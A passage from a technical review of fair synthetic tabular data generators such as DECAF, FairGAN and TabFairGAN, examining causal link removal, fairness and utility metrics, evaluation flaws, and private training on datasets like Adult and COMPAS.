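Suppose the user has removed the link from race to loan. The first three steps are unchanged, but in step 4 the program draws a substitute race, say "white". The approval probability becomes 0.55, and with the same noise the loan is approved. The finished record still lists the applicant as Black. If the draw had been "Black", the loan would have been refused. Averaged over many draws, the approval rate for high-income applicants in the south is 45%, whatever their race.

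Because the links are cut only when generating data, one trained model can produce tables for several definitions of fairness, unlike CFGAN.

### Three settings

van Breugel and colleagues give a rule for which links to cut in each setting:

- **No direct use of S**, or fairness through unawareness, cuts the link between S and Y. If both influence some third column, such as the interest rate charged later, it also cuts one of the links to that column. Otherwise a classifier that used the interest rate to predict the decision would have a reason to use race too.
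- **Conditional fairness** requires predictions to be independent of S among people with the same values in certain admissible columns, which the user judges legitimate. It cuts the links between Y and columns that still depend on S once the admissible columns are known.
- **Demographic parity** cuts the links between Y and every column that depends on S.

Applied to the lender, with income as the admissible column, the settings give these results:

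| Setting | Links to loan removed | Data gap | Most accurate rule for a classifier | Gap among real applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cuts | None | 0.44 | White: approve if high income or north; Black: only if both | 0.84 |
| No direct use | Race | 0.24 | Approve if high income and north | 0.40 |
| Conditional fairness | Race, district | 0.06 | Approve if high income | 0.20 |
| Demographic parity | Race, district, income | 0 | Refuse everyone | 0 |

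Cutting the direct link does more than deleting the race column from the real table. In the real table, 49.5% of low-income applicants in the north get a loan, partly because most of them are white, and deleting the column doesn't change that rate. Cutting the link lowers it to 45%, because living in the north no longer acts as a proxy for being white.

Conditional fairness leaves a larger gap among real applicants than in the data, because the classifier turns a higher chance of approval into certain approval. But applicants with the same income get the same decision, which is all conditional fairness requires here.

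Demographic parity leaves the lender with a useless classifier. All three columns are race or depend on it, so removing their links to the decision makes the approval rate 45% for everyone, and nothing in the table predicts the label. A column that influenced the decision but was unrelated to race would keep its link and still help predict the label.

### Why the result should hold for real people

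DECAF cuts links into the label. Cutting the links from race to income, district and loan instead would also reduce the gap in the synthetic data to zero, but the synthetic loan decisions would still depend on income and district. A classifier trained on this data would therefore approve high earners in the north. That rule has a gap of 0.40 among real applicants, whose income and district depend on race.

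The guarantee holds because, in a causal graph, the best predictor of a label needs only the label's parents, its children and its children's other parents, together called the Markov boundary. Once these are known, the remaining columns give no further information about the label. If every column in the label's boundary in the synthetic graph is independent of S in the real data, the best predictor's predictions for real people are also independent of S, since it uses only those columns. The same argument works for conditional fairness if the columns are independent of S given the admissible ones.

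DECAF's fairness guarantee covers predictions about real people, unlike FairGAN's theory. However, it assumes the best possible predictor, a generator that has learned every column correctly, and a graph that represents the real dependencies.

### The Credit Approval experiment

van Breugel and colleagues tested DECAF on Adult, and also on Credit Approval, a table of 690 anonymised credit applications. In Credit Approval they added the bias themselves, so they knew exactly what DECAF had to remove. They chose one ethnic group and changed its approvals to refusals with probability β, which created a direct link from ethnicity to the label. The higher β was, the stronger the bias. They used a causal-discovery algorithm to find the rest of the graph.

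Van Breugel and colleagues measured unfairness by the parity gap and by how much a classifier's predictions changed when they changed only a person's ethnicity. When no links were removed, DECAF's data led to increasingly unfair predictions as β rose. They describe the no-direct-use and parity settings as similar to FairGAN in removing bias and better in precision, recall and AUROC. The conditional setting removed the same links as the parity setting on this graph, so the experiment doesn't test the two settings separately.

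Adding a single direct link makes the task easy for DECAF, which only needs to cut that link, whereas FairGAN has to use a few hundred records to learn what to remove. An appendix table also lists parity gaps for FairGAN that fit poorly with the description "similar", without giving the β at which they were measured.

*[Re] Replication Study of DECAF* failed to reproduce this experiment, though it made considerable changes to the setup. It did reproduce most of the utility results on Adult. The fairness results on Adult generally showed the same trends as the original ones, but the numbers were not comparable. The original code was incomplete, and the replication had to rewrite or add large parts of it. The Credit Approval result is therefore weak evidence that DECAF is better than FairGAN.

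### When the graph is wrong

Someone has to draw the causal graph or find it with an algorithm. Some errors in the graph are harmless. For example, if the lender's graph had an arrow from district to race instead of from race to district, it would still imply the same independences, and DECAF would cut the same links to the loan decision.

A missing arrow can be much worse. Suppose the graph has no link between race and district. The parity setting then cuts the links from race and income to the loan but keeps the one from district, because district appears unrelated to race. The two are unrelated in the synthetic table, so the data gap is zero. But a classifier trained on this table approves everyone in the north, which means 80% of real white applicants and 20% of real Black applicants. A test on synthetic rows would not reveal this gap of 0.60.

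DECAF assumes that no unrecorded factor influences two of the columns, and similar errors occur when one does. For example, if family history affects both a person's recorded race and the district they live in, the two columns are correlated even though neither causes the other. A graph with arrows only for direct causes would omit this link, so DECAF would keep a column that reveals race.

### Unfamiliar inputs and equalized odds

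Substitute values can also create combinations of parents that rarely or never occur in the real data. In Adult, the income generator might receive "husband" with a substitute sex of "female". It has almost no examples of this combination to learn from, so its output could be far off even if the causal graph is correct.

Unlike FairGAN+, DECAF has no setting for equalized odds. Among the lender's approved applicants, white people still have higher incomes on average than Black people. A rule that uses income will therefore generally give the two groups different true-positive rates, even if the synthetic table has no direct link from race to loan.

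### GAN extensions in 2025 and 2026

The most informative test of DECAF's settings is by Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026), in *Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families*. They also transferred link removal to generators that are not GANs. Their four causal GANs were DECAF, a version with CTGAN's encoding, and a differentially private version of each. They drew the causal graphs for Adult and COMPAS by hand and tested a random forest on real records. These are averages for the four GANs, leaving out runs in which the classifier performed poorly even without cuts:

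| Setting | Adult, classifier gap | Adult, AUROC | COMPAS, classifier gap | COMPAS, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cuts | 0.164 | 0.770 | 0.254 | 0.653 |
| No direct use | 0.144 | 0.762 | 0.216 | 0.649 |
| Conditional fairness | 0.036 | 0.612 | 0.219 | 0.620 |
| Demographic parity | 0.018 | 0.535 | 0.160 | 0.554 |

On Adult, the effect of cutting the direct link was too small to distinguish from chance. This fits CFGAN's experiment, in which Adult had no direct discrimination and most of the total effect ran through marital status. The parity setting nearly eliminated the gap, but its AUROC of 0.535 was barely better than guessing. As with the lender, most of what predicts income in Adult depends on a protected attribute.

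In theory, the parity cuts should leave no gap, so the gap of 0.160 that remained on COMPAS is harder to explain. The hand-drawn graph may be missing some dependencies. For example, race does not cause age, but if defendants of different races differ in age, a link from age to reoffending can still produce a gap. Generator errors could also be a reason.

Choosing the admissible columns is also a value judgement, and it changes what conditional fairness means. In one test on Adult, Golob and colleagues treated education, occupation, working hours and type of employer as admissible. In another, they allowed only years of education and working hours. A shorter list requires more cuts and brings the result closer to demographic parity.

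DECAF reproduced the Adult dataset poorly. Golob and colleagues compared the distributions of pairs of columns in the real and synthetic tables, and DECAF's average score was 0.597 (0 means identical and 1 means no overlap). Adding noise to its training for differential privacy made it even less reliable, and it gave every row the same label in 168 of 360 runs. With CTGAN's encoding, this happened in 1 of 360 runs, so better encoding can fix at least this failure.

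Other recent work tries to avoid relying on a hand-drawn graph. *DAGAF* (2026) presents a GAN framework that learns the graph and generates the table jointly. *Causal-Aware Tabular GANs with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extracts a graph from the data, then trains a WGAN-GP generator for each column, using reinforcement learning to preserve the causal relationships. It aims for realistic data rather than fairness. It also warns that generators can learn spurious correlations if the causal order is wrong. A graph learned this way could replace the hand-drawn one in DECAF, but a person would still have to decide which of its arrows are fair.

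## How utility and fairness are tested, and how WGAN-GP and FairGAN compare

The DECAF paper contains the most direct comparison of WGAN-GP and FairGAN. On the Adult dataset, a classifier trained on WGAN-GP's data performed about as well as one trained on real data and was about as unfair. Training on FairGAN's data roughly halved the classifier's fairness gap while slightly lowering AUROC. Such results are reliable only if the tests are, and several papers on fair GANs use tests in which a useless classifier would get an excellent fairness score.

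### What the utility measures miss

Accuracy is a poor measure for Adult because predicting a low income for everyone is 75% accurate. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by calculating accuracy separately for people with each label, then averaging the two. A classifier that gives everyone the same prediction has a balanced accuracy of 0.5, however rare either label is.

AUROC depends only on how a classifier ranks people, but the parity gap also depends on the threshold for a favourable decision. In the bank's table, a classifier that uses only working hours would score full-time applicants 0.67 and part-time ones 0.225, their approval rates. Its AUROC is 0.71, counting ties as half. If the bank approves everyone with a score above 0.5, the gap is 0.40. If it requires 0.7, it approves nobody and the gap is zero, but the AUROC is still 0.71. A classifier that never approves anyone could therefore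 look both useful and fair in a paper that reports only these two numbers.

F1 depends on which label counts as positive. *Data Utility Improvement Experiment for DECAF*, by the GitHub user lone17, tested DECAF on Adult with code adapted from the replication study. The published scores make sense only if low income, the more common label, is the positive one. With no links cut, F1 was 0.816 and AUROC was 0.729. In a modified parity setting, F1 rose to 0.852 while AUROC fell to 0.504, no better than guessing. Predicting a low income for everyone would give an F1 of about 0.86, so F1 rose because the classifier had stopped distinguishing low incomes from high ones.

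These AUROC values also seem to come from yes-or-no predictions instead of scores, in which case AUROC equals balanced accuracy. For the classifier trained on real data, the listed precision and recall imply a balanced accuracy of about 0.77, close to the listed AUROC of 0.764. AUROC calculated from scores usually exceeds 0.9 on Adult, so values from different papers may not be comparable.

Precision and recall can also describe the synthetic rows themselves, as in *TABFAIRGDT* (Panagiotou, Ronval and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a fair generator made of decision trees. Each real record is the centre of a sphere that reaches to its nearest neighbour. Precision is the share of synthetic records that fall inside at least one of these spheres, so it is low if many rows are unrealistic. Recall is the share of real records that fall inside at least one sphere drawn around a synthetic record,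 so it is low if the generator misses some kinds of people. Two variants are density, which counts how many real spheres each synthetic record falls into, and coverage, the share of real spheres that contain a synthetic record.

Precision and recall are poor measures of how often each combination of values occurs. All eight combinations of sex, hours and decision occur in the bank's table, so a generator that produced each of them equally often would have perfect precision and recall, even though it had erased every relationship between the columns. A generator that copied real people's records would also score perfectly. To detect copying, Panagiotou and colleagues divide the distance from synthetic records to the nearest real ones by the distance between neighbouring real records. A ratio below 1 suggests copying. For TabFairGAN, the ratio averaged 2.44 over six datasets, with a precision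 of 0.61 and a recall of 0.71, so its rows were not copies but many were unrealistic.

TabFairGAN generated many records that list women as husbands and men as wives. Panagiotou and colleagues point out that such records might make a classifier fairer by confusing it, but that similar errors in a medical table could be dangerous.

### The DECAF paper's comparison on Adult

van Breugel and colleagues ran each method ten times, trained a neural network on the resulting data and tested it on 2,000 real records. Besides the parity gap, they measured the direct use of sex in the same way as for ethnicity in Credit Approval, by changing only that column. The network must therefore have received the sex column, which Xu and Zhang withheld from their classifiers. These are the averages:

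| Training data | AUROC | Direct use of S | Classifier gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.807 | 0.116 | 0.180 |
| Plain GAN | 0.567 | 0.023 | 0.089 |
| WGAN-GP | 0.798 | 0.120 | 0.189 |
| FairGAN | 0.766 | 0.009 | 0.097 |
| DECAF, no cuts | 0.781 | 0.152 | 0.198 |
| DECAF, no direct use | 0.765 | 0.004 | 0.054 |
| DECAF, conditional fairness | 0.769 | 0.003 | 0.039 |
| DECAF, demographic parity | 0.672 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

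WGAN-GP behaved as the theory predicts for a faithful copy. Its AUROC was 0.009 below that of real data, and its gap was about the same. (With 2,000 test records, a gap of this size has a sampling error of roughly 0.015, so the difference between 0.189 and 0.180 means nothing.)

FairGAN's gap was 49% smaller than WGAN-GP's, and its AUROC was 0.032 lower. FairGAN almost eliminated the direct use of sex, so nearly all the remaining gap must come through other columns. This fits the earlier analysis of its objective, which leaves the links between proxies and income mostly intact.

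The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of FairGAN's second discriminator, because FairGAN and WGAN-GP also differ in their loss and in how they encode columns. The plain GAN is not a good control either, because its AUROC was barely above chance, while the plain GAN that Xu and Zhang trained with medGAN's decoder produced data almost as useful as the real table.

van Breugel and colleagues explain the trade-off by their choice of test data. They measure utility on the original, biased records, so a method that changes how the label depends on the other columns has to lose some of it. The parity setting changes this most and has the lowest AUROC of the DECAF settings. They also note that someone who cares only about performance would choose WGAN-GP or DECAF without cuts, the most biased options in the table.

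If the recorded labels are unfair, some of the lost AUROC only reflects the classifier's disagreement with unfair decisions. Adult has no fair labels to compare with, so it can't be used to measure how much. An experiment that adds known bias to a table could test classifiers on the original labels instead.

Van Breugel and colleagues don't say whether they set the 2,000 records aside before training the generators. They also give Adult's size as over 65,000 rows in one place and 32,561, the size of the standard training file, in another. Their AUROC of 0.807 for real data is low for Adult, which could mean that the network was weak or that they calculated AUROC from yes-or-no predictions.

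Later results also differ from the 0.054 gap for DECAF without direct use. Golob and colleagues found that cutting the direct link reduced the gap only from 0.164 to 0.144. In lone17's experiment, it fell from 0.347 to 0.297. lone17's experiment is a personal project and deserves less weight, but both results suggest that DECAF's advantage over FairGAN at equal AUROC may not be reliable. According to *[Re] Replication Study of DECAF*, the original description can be interpreted in several ways, which could explain part of the difference.

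FairGAN's advantage over a Wasserstein GAN did not extend to the paper's other dataset, Credit Approval, where the appendix lists a gap of 0.510 for FairGAN and 0.520 for the Wasserstein GAN.

### Why FairGAN's gap is 0.097 here and about 0.05 in its own paper

Xu and Zhang's own gaps for FairGAN ranged from 0.0461 with a linear support vector machine to 0.0754 with a decision tree. Several differences between the experiments could account for the larger gap in the DECAF paper:

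- **The sex column.** Only van Breugel and colleagues gave it to the classifier. But the direct use of sex was just 0.009, so this explains little.
- **The classifier.** A neural network can learn combinations of proxies that a linear support vector machine misses.
- **Data preparation.** Xu and Zhang turned every column into categories, which blurs ages and working hours. The two teams also seem to have used different numbers of rows.
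- **The metric.** van Breugel and colleagues take the absolute value of the gap, so positive and negative gaps can't cancel out. If FairGAN's gaps follow a bell curve with the average and spread that Xu and Zhang reported, this would raise 0.046 only to about 0.052.
- **Chance.** Xu and Zhang's average comes from only five very different tables, so a true gap near 0.10 is possible.

The original gap of 0.046 is probably optimistic. Xu and Zhang's later test with logistic regression, in the FairGAN+ paper, found a gap of 0.0901, close to the 0.097 in the DECAF paper. FairGAN trained on Adult is therefore likely to have a gap nearer 0.09.

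### How a useless classifier passes a fairness test

Le Quy and colleagues trained a neural network on TabFairGAN's version of Adult, with sex as the protected attribute. The network's parity gap and its differences in true-positive and false-positive rates were all 0.0. But its balanced accuracy was 0.5, so it must have made the same prediction for all or nearly all people. Its accuracy was still 0.72 because most people in the test records had low incomes.

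A method should therefore have to beat a simple lottery. (This baseline and the calculations from it are our own.) Take a classifier with AUROC A and parity gap g. For a random share r of people, replace the score with that of someone picked at random from the whole population. The replaced scores have the same distribution in both groups, so the new values are

gap = (1 − r) · g

AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − r) · (A − 0.5)

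So a lottery that halves the gap also halves the classifier's advantage over guessing. The next table applies this to the DECAF paper's results, starting from the classifier trained on real data, and to Golob and colleagues' results, starting from their causal GANs without cuts.

| Method and dataset | Classifier gap | AUROC | AUROC of a lottery with the same gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GAN, Adult | 0.089 | 0.567 | 0.652 |
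| FairGAN, Adult | 0.097 | 0.766 | 0.665 |
| DECAF, parity, Adult (2021) | 0.001 | 0.672 | 0.502 |
| Causal GANs, parity, Adult (2026) | 0.018 | 0.535 | 0.530 |
| Causal GANs, conditional, COMPAS (2026) | 0.219 | 0.620 | 0.632 |
| Causal GANs, parity, COMPAS (2026) | 0.160 | 0.554 | 0.596 |

FairGAN is clearly better than the lottery. The plain GAN is worse, although its gap is smaller than FairGAN's. In the 2026 experiment, the parity setting barely matched the lottery on Adult, and both settings did worse than the lottery on COMPAS. These results are much less favourable to causal GANs than those in the original DECAF paper.

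### Did FairFinGAN's tests use real records?

Le Quy and colleagues compared FairFinGAN with CTGAN and TabFairGAN by training four kinds of classifier on each synthetic table. They used five-fold cross-validation, which divides a table into five parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other four. They don't say whether the test parts contained real or synthetic records, but their results strongly suggest synthetic ones.

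The clearest evidence that the classifiers were tested on different records comes from the German credit dataset, where 70% of the real customers have good credit. Logistic regression had a balanced accuracy of 0.5 and no parity gap whether it was trained on CTGAN's data or on data from FairFinGAN's parity version, so both models evidently labelled every customer a good risk. On real records, both would be 70% accurate. Their listed accuracies are 0.8125 and 0.7346, which makes sense only if their test sets had different shares of good customers. Likewise, the constant classifier on Adult would have been 75% accurate on real records, but its listed accuracy is 72%.

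CTGAN's scores on Adult fit this explanation too:

| Classifier | Accuracy, real data | Accuracy, CTGAN | Balanced accuracy, real data | Balanced accuracy, CTGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.7742 | 0.8123 | 0.5571 | 0.5104 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.7718 | 0.8127 | 0.6228 | 0.5832 |
| Decision tree | 0.8094 | 0.8180 | 0.7491 | 0.7123 |
| Logistic regression | 0.7878 | 0.8191 | 0.6194 | 0.5603 |

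All four methods produced a more accurate classifier from CTGAN's imperfect copy of Adult than from Adult itself, probably because CTGAN generated too few high earners. If only about 19% of its rows have high incomes, predicting a low income for everyone is 81% accurate on those rows. Balanced accuracy removes this advantage, and by that measure CTGAN is worse than the real data every time.

If the test records were synthetic, none of the results in the eight classifier tables directly show how the classifiers would perform on real people. They don't show that FairFinGAN preserves utility, since each generator had its own test set and some of those sets were easier than others. The fairness results are equally doubtful, because a test on synthetic rows misses any bias that returns through proxies for the protected attribute in real data. For a decision tree trained on TabFairGAN's version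 of Adult, Le Quy and colleagues list a parity gap of 0.0265, almost the same as the data gap of 0.0273. Rajabi and Garibay measured 0.082 on real records. FairFinGAN's data gaps are unaffected, since they describe only the synthetic labels. Checking the published code could settle whether the test records were synthetic.

The classifiers were also weak when trained on real data. On Adult, their parity gaps ranged from 0.0242 for the neural network to 0.1989 for the decision tree. On German credit, the neural network was only 48% accurate, far less accurate than labelling everyone a good risk. All four classifiers used the default settings of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and some probably needed tuning.

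### Other tests from 2025 and 2026

Panagiotou and colleagues tested TabFairGAN against their own method in a better-designed experiment. They split each dataset three ways and set a third of the real records aside before training any generator. The classifier was LightGBM, a strong method based on decision trees. The protected attribute was marital status in Bank and sex in the other datasets.

| Dataset | Gap, real data | Gap, TabFairGAN | AUROC, real data | AUROC, TabFairGAN |
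|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.178 | 0.043 ± 0.025 | 0.926 | 0.830 |
| Dutch census | 0.188 | 0.163 ± 0.005 | 0.896 | 0.883 |
| Bank | 0.038 | 0.071 ± 0.017 | 0.931 | 0.716 |
| KDD census | 0.046 | 0.181 ± 0.036 | 0.948 | 0.827 |
| Utah income | 0.196 | 0.086 ± 0.062 | 0.889 | 0.840 |
| Alabama income | 0.111 | 0.025 ± 0.004 | 0.857 | 0.822 |

TabFairGAN reduced the gap on four datasets, always with a much higher AUROC than the lottery. On Bank and KDD census, it increased the gap and greatly lowered the AUROC. Panagiotou and colleagues attribute this to the number of columns and the rarity of the favourable label, which about 12% of people have in Bank and 6% in KDD census. Alternatively, TabFairGAN's signed penalty may have reversed the gap, since they set the fairness weight to 1 on every dataset. Their table can't confirm this, because all its gaps are positive and may be absolute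 values.

Their summary is unfair to TabFairGAN because it includes datasets on which that method failed but leaves out such datasets for three other methods. The 26% average increase in the gap reported for TabFairGAN covers all six datasets, including the two failures. Under the summary's stated rule of leaving out failures, TabFairGAN reduced the gap by 56% and lowered AUROC by 5%.

Liu, Deho and colleagues (2025), in *Can Synthetic Data be Fair and Private?*, compared DECAF with three other GANs and a small language model on three education datasets. They concluded that DECAF best balanced privacy and fairness. On records from the Open University, it scored highest on fairness (0.91, compared with 0.86 for real data). But classifiers trained on its data were close to guessing, with an AUROC of 0.51, compared with 0.62 for real data.

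Liu and colleagues use a fairness score that can be high even for a classifier that makes the same prediction for everyone. The score is 1 minus the average of three absolute differences between the groups: in error rates, in true-positive rates, and in ROC curves, which plot the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. A classifier that predicts a pass for every student has identical true-positive rates and ROC curves in both groups, so the groups can differ only in error rates, by the same amount as their pass rates. If that difference were 10 percentage points, the classifier would score 0.97, higher than any result Liu and colleagues report for the three datasets. They also seem to have generated the synthetic tables before setting aside the real test records, so the generators may already have trained on those records.

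*FairTabGen* (2025) describes another alternative to DECAF and compares the two on health records, using models trained on synthetic data and tested on real data. DECAF had the higher AUROC, while FairTabGen had better precision and recall, a smaller parity gap and less direct use of the protected attribute. This comparison comes from FairTabGen's own developers, so it is not independent evidence against DECAF.

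### Adult and COMPAS as test data

Testing on Adult alone can be misleading. TabFairGAN reduced the classifier gap by 76% on Adult but by only 13% on the Dutch census, and it almost quadrupled the gap on KDD census, another American income dataset.

Adult's proportions are also dated. In the more recent Utah data, 44% of people have the favourable label, compared with a quarter in Adult, so a classifier that always predicts a low income no longer looks accurate. Utah and Alabama involve the same kind of prediction, but their gaps on real data differ by 0.085. Panagiotou and colleagues chose these states for their large differences between men and women, so the states are not typical of the country. Using several of them still shows how much a result depends on the population.

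The difficulty of the COMPAS task depends on the choice of label. Rajabi and Garibay's decision tree predicted the program's own risk score with 90% accuracy, helped partly by the supervision column. In Golob and colleagues' experiment, where the label appears to be reoffending, AUROC was only 0.653 even without cuts.

Neither label records whether a person committed another crime. A generator that closes the gap between racial groups will lose accuracy when tested on arrests, whether the gap exists because police arrest Black defendants more readily for the same behaviour or because the groups really do reoffend at different rates. A test on COMPAS can't distinguish these cases, so it can show that a method changes the predictions as intended but not that the new predictions are more just.

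### Choosing the fairness weight and repeating runs

A fairness weight of 1 is not equivalent in FairGAN and TabFairGAN, so comparing two methods at one weight each can make either look better. If one method has a gap of 0.04 and an AUROC of 0.83 and the other has a gap of 0.08 and an AUROC of 0.90, the second might have the higher AUROC at every gap once its weight is raised. Trying many weights and comparing utility at equal gaps is more informative, as Xu and Zhang and Panagiotou and colleagues partly do with their graphs. The lottery is especially useful at high weights, where Eitan and colleagues observed that TabFairGAN can collapse to a single label.

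Researchers also have to use separate real records to choose the weight and to run the final test, or they may select a lucky result. Suppose a method's true gap is 0.046 at every setting, but a small test set adds random errors with a standard deviation of 0.042. The smallest of five measured gaps would then average about −0.003, so a researcher who picked the best of five settings would wrongly report near-perfect parity.

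The number of runs a comparison needs depends on where the variation comes from. Panagiotou and colleagues found much more variation between splits of the data than between repeated runs on the same split, so they ran each generator once per split. But Xu and Zhang's five FairGAN tables varied widely even though all were modelled on the same data. If two methods each have a standard deviation of 0.04 between runs, detecting a difference of 0.03 in their average gaps with 80% probability takes about 28 runs of each, whereas most comparisons have used between three and ten.

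Small test sets add more noise. One dataset used by Liu and colleagues covers 395 students, of whom only about 119 were in the test set. Differences of a few hundredths between fairness scores on this dataset are therefore not meaningful.

### What a sound comparison has to report

A comparison of fair GANs needs to give readers enough information to rule out these errors:

- **Test records.** The researchers should state that they tested on real people whose records they had set aside before training the generator, and before choosing its settings or causal graph.
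- **Fairness.** They should give the data gap and the classifier gap with their signs, the differences in true-positive and false-positive rates, and whether the classifier received the protected attribute.
- **Utility at the same threshold.** Balanced accuracy and each group's rate of favourable predictions reveal a classifier that treats everyone alike because it has learned nothing.
- **Baselines.** These should include real data, a lottery, and the same generator without its fairness term. Golob and colleagues do the last of these by pairing each run that has cuts with one that has none.
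- **Several fairness weights.** Results across a range of weights let readers compare methods at equal gaps.
- **Variation.** The spread should cover separately trained generators and different splits of the data, along with the number of people from each group in the test set.

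## Fair GANs against newer generators and against correcting the classifier

Other kinds of generator can now do what fair GANs were designed for, usually with higher fidelity. DECAF's link removal also works in diffusion models and simple statistical models, and a generator made of decision trees reduces the parity gap more reliably than TabFairGAN. Another option is to leave the synthetic table biased and correct the classifier trained on it. Adjusting the classifier's predictions often gives a better balance of fairness and utility, but someone who publishes a table can't make its users do this.

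### DECAF's cuts in ten generators

The 2026 results for causal GANs given earlier come from a larger experiment, in which Golob and colleagues applied DECAF's three settings to ten generators. They completed 2,640 runs on Adult and COMPAS. The generators belong to four families:

- **Marginal-based generators** (MST, PrivBayes and PrivSyn) count how often values occur together in selected columns, add noise to the counts for privacy, and draw rows from a distribution that fits the noisy counts.
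- **Causal GANs** are the four versions of DECAF described earlier.
- **Causal diffusion** replaces each of DECAF's column generators with a small network that learns to turn noise into values for that column, given the column's parents. It also has a private version.
- **Causal TabPFN** generates columns with TabPFN, a network pretrained on many artificial tables that can predict a column from example rows without further training.

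DECAF uses a directed graph, whereas a marginal-based generator only selects which pairs of columns to measure together. Golob and colleagues therefore made the generator skip any pair that would create a forbidden path from the protected attribute to the label. Skipping these pairs uses none of the privacy budget because the generator never measures them.

DECAF had by far the lowest fidelity of the generators without private training. On Adult, the average distance between the real and synthetic distributions of column pairs was 0.597 for DECAF, 0.103 for causal diffusion, 0.057 for TabPFN and 0.047 for MST. This measure favours MST, which fits pairs of columns directly. MST's data were less useful for prediction, with an AUROC of 0.742 on real people, compared with 0.819 for causal diffusion and 0.839 for PrivBayes.

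Cutting links raised the distance by an average of only 0.001 in the conditional-fairness setting and 0.004 in the parity setting, probably because most pairs of columns don't include the label. Overall fidelity is therefore a poor measure of how a cut affects the label.

The next table shows the effect of the conditional-fairness cut on a random forest tested on real people. It leaves out runs in which the classifier performed poorly even without cuts. The private generators had a privacy budget of ε = 10.

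| Dataset | Family | Gap before | Gap after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Marginal-based | 0.210 | 0.125 | 0.794 | 0.737 |
| | Causal GANs | 0.164 | 0.036 | 0.770 | 0.612 |
| | Causal diffusion | 0.159 | 0.039 | 0.805 | 0.622 |
| COMPAS | Marginal-based | 0.234 | 0.178 | 0.662 | 0.644 |
| | Causal GANs | 0.254 | 0.219 | 0.653 | 0.620 |
| | Causal diffusion | 0.218 | 0.159 | 0.647 | 0.601 |

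The causal GANs did about as well as causal diffusion on Adult. On COMPAS, their reduction of 0.035 had a margin of error of 0.038, so it could be due to chance. With TabPFN, the cut removed 60% of the gap on Adult and lowered AUROC by 0.19. TabPFN's data were the most useful of the four families on average, but they also had the largest gap before the cut.

Removing a link reduced the gap by about 0.03 in either kind of graph, but lowered AUROC by an average of 0.033 with a causal graph and only 0.014 with a marginal-based one. Golob and colleagues explain that a marginal-based generator never learns the excluded pair and fits the remaining ones as usual. In DECAF and causal diffusion, removing a link can create the unfamiliar combinations of parents described earlier.

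### How much of the gain is lost accuracy

A classifier that has learned less usually has a smaller gap, so some of the reduction can be achieved without a causal graph. To measure how much, Golob and colleagues ran a separate study on 11 datasets. They took a synthetic table without cuts and scrambled its labels until the classifier had lost as much AUROC as it would from a cut, then compared the two reductions in the gap.

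With TabPFN, scrambling the labels achieved 98% of the reduction from the parity setting and 82% of the reduction from the conditional-fairness setting. With causal diffusion, it achieved 96% and 75%. Choosing links with a causal graph therefore added almost nothing to demographic parity and a modest amount to conditional fairness.

By our own calculation, the lottery described earlier, which randomly replaces some people's scores, gives a similar estimate for the families in the table. On Adult, a lottery that lost as much AUROC as the conditional-fairness cut would achieve 80% of the cut's reduction in the gap for causal diffusion and 75% for the causal GANs, but only 48% for the marginal-based generators. On COMPAS, it would reduce the gap more than the cut did for causal diffusion and the causal GANs, but would achieve only 46% of the cut's reduction for the marginal-based generators.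 The marginal-based generators leave the largest gap on Adult, but more of their improvement comes from removing the intended links.

### Training a fair GAN privately

Most neural generators with differential privacy train with a method called DP-SGD. Hyrup, Panagiotou and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Under Rényi Differential Privacy for Fair and Private Data*, describe its main steps:

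1. Include each real record in the batch with a small fixed probability.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss separately for each record.
3. Scale down any gradient whose norm exceeds a fixed limit.
4. Add up the gradients, add random noise in proportion to the limit, and update the weights.

An accounting method adds up the privacy loss from all the updates to determine how much noise the program needs to stay within the privacy budget. If gradients are clipped to a maximum norm of 1, a record whose gradient has norm 0.5 keeps its full influence, while one with norm 4 loses three-quarters of it. The model often fits records from a small group poorly, which gives them large gradients, so clipping can weaken their influence most.

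In a GAN, only the discriminator or critic needs private training, because the generator gets information from the real records only through it. Anything computed from a private result without using the real records again stays private.

By this reasoning, TabFairGAN's penalty and FairGAN's second discriminator need no extra privacy budget, because they use only generated records. FairGAN's autoencoder, FairGAN+'s classifier and FairFinGAN's fixed classifier learn from real records, so each would need private training. Cutting edges from DECAF's causal graph needs no extra budget, but discovering the graph from the data would.

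Privately trained DECAF collapsed to a single label in 168 of 360 runs, but causal diffusion never did. Golob and colleagues blame the combination of private training and a weight-clipped discriminator, but elsewhere they call the same discriminator a WGAN-GP, which would not clip its weights. The cause is uncertain, though the encoding must have played some part, since using CTGAN's encoding almost eliminated the problem.

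Among the generators that worked, the privacy budget made little difference to fairness. Across the private generators, the average gap after the conditional-fairness cut stayed between 0.09 and 0.13 at budgets of 1, 10 and 1,000, the last of which provides almost no privacy.

PF-WGAN, which adds parity and privacy terms to WGAN-GP, avoids noisy training by using a weaker form of privacy. Its privacy term is based on the share of real records that are closer to a synthetic record than to any other real one. *Privacy-Preserving Fair Synthetic Tabular Data* compares it on four datasets with WGAN-GP, TabFairGAN and ADS-GAN, an earlier GAN with the same privacy measure. PF-WGAN came closest to parity on three of the datasets. It was more private than WGAN-GP and TabFairGAN but less private than ADS-GAN. A good score on this measure means the synthetic data contains few near-copies of real records,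 but unlike differential privacy, it does not limit what an attacker could learn about the people in them.

### TabFairGDT: decision trees instead of networks

TabFairGDT generates a table one column at a time. It draws the first column from the real values. For every later column, it trains a decision tree on the real table to predict that column from the earlier ones. Each leaf stores how often each value of the column occurs in a group of similar records. To generate a value, it finds the leaf that fits the synthetic record so far and draws from the frequencies stored there.

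TabFairGDT generates the protected attribute second to last and the label last. Because it draws a person's sex after their relationship status, it produced no female husbands on the Adult dataset, unlike TabFairGAN.

The fairness step changes only the tree for the label:

1. Compute the parity gap in the tree's predictions.
2. Find the leaves where reversing the prediction would reduce the gap.
3. Select the leaves that reduce it most for the accuracy lost, until the gap is gone.
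4. In each selected leaf, change the probability p of a favourable label to (1 − λ)p + λ(1 − p).

The fairness weight λ lies between 0 and 1. If p is 0.8, λ = 0.3 lowers it to 0.62. With λ = 1, the formula gives 0.2, but the example in the paper gives 0. This discrepancy matters because Panagiotou and colleagues used λ = 1 in their main comparison.

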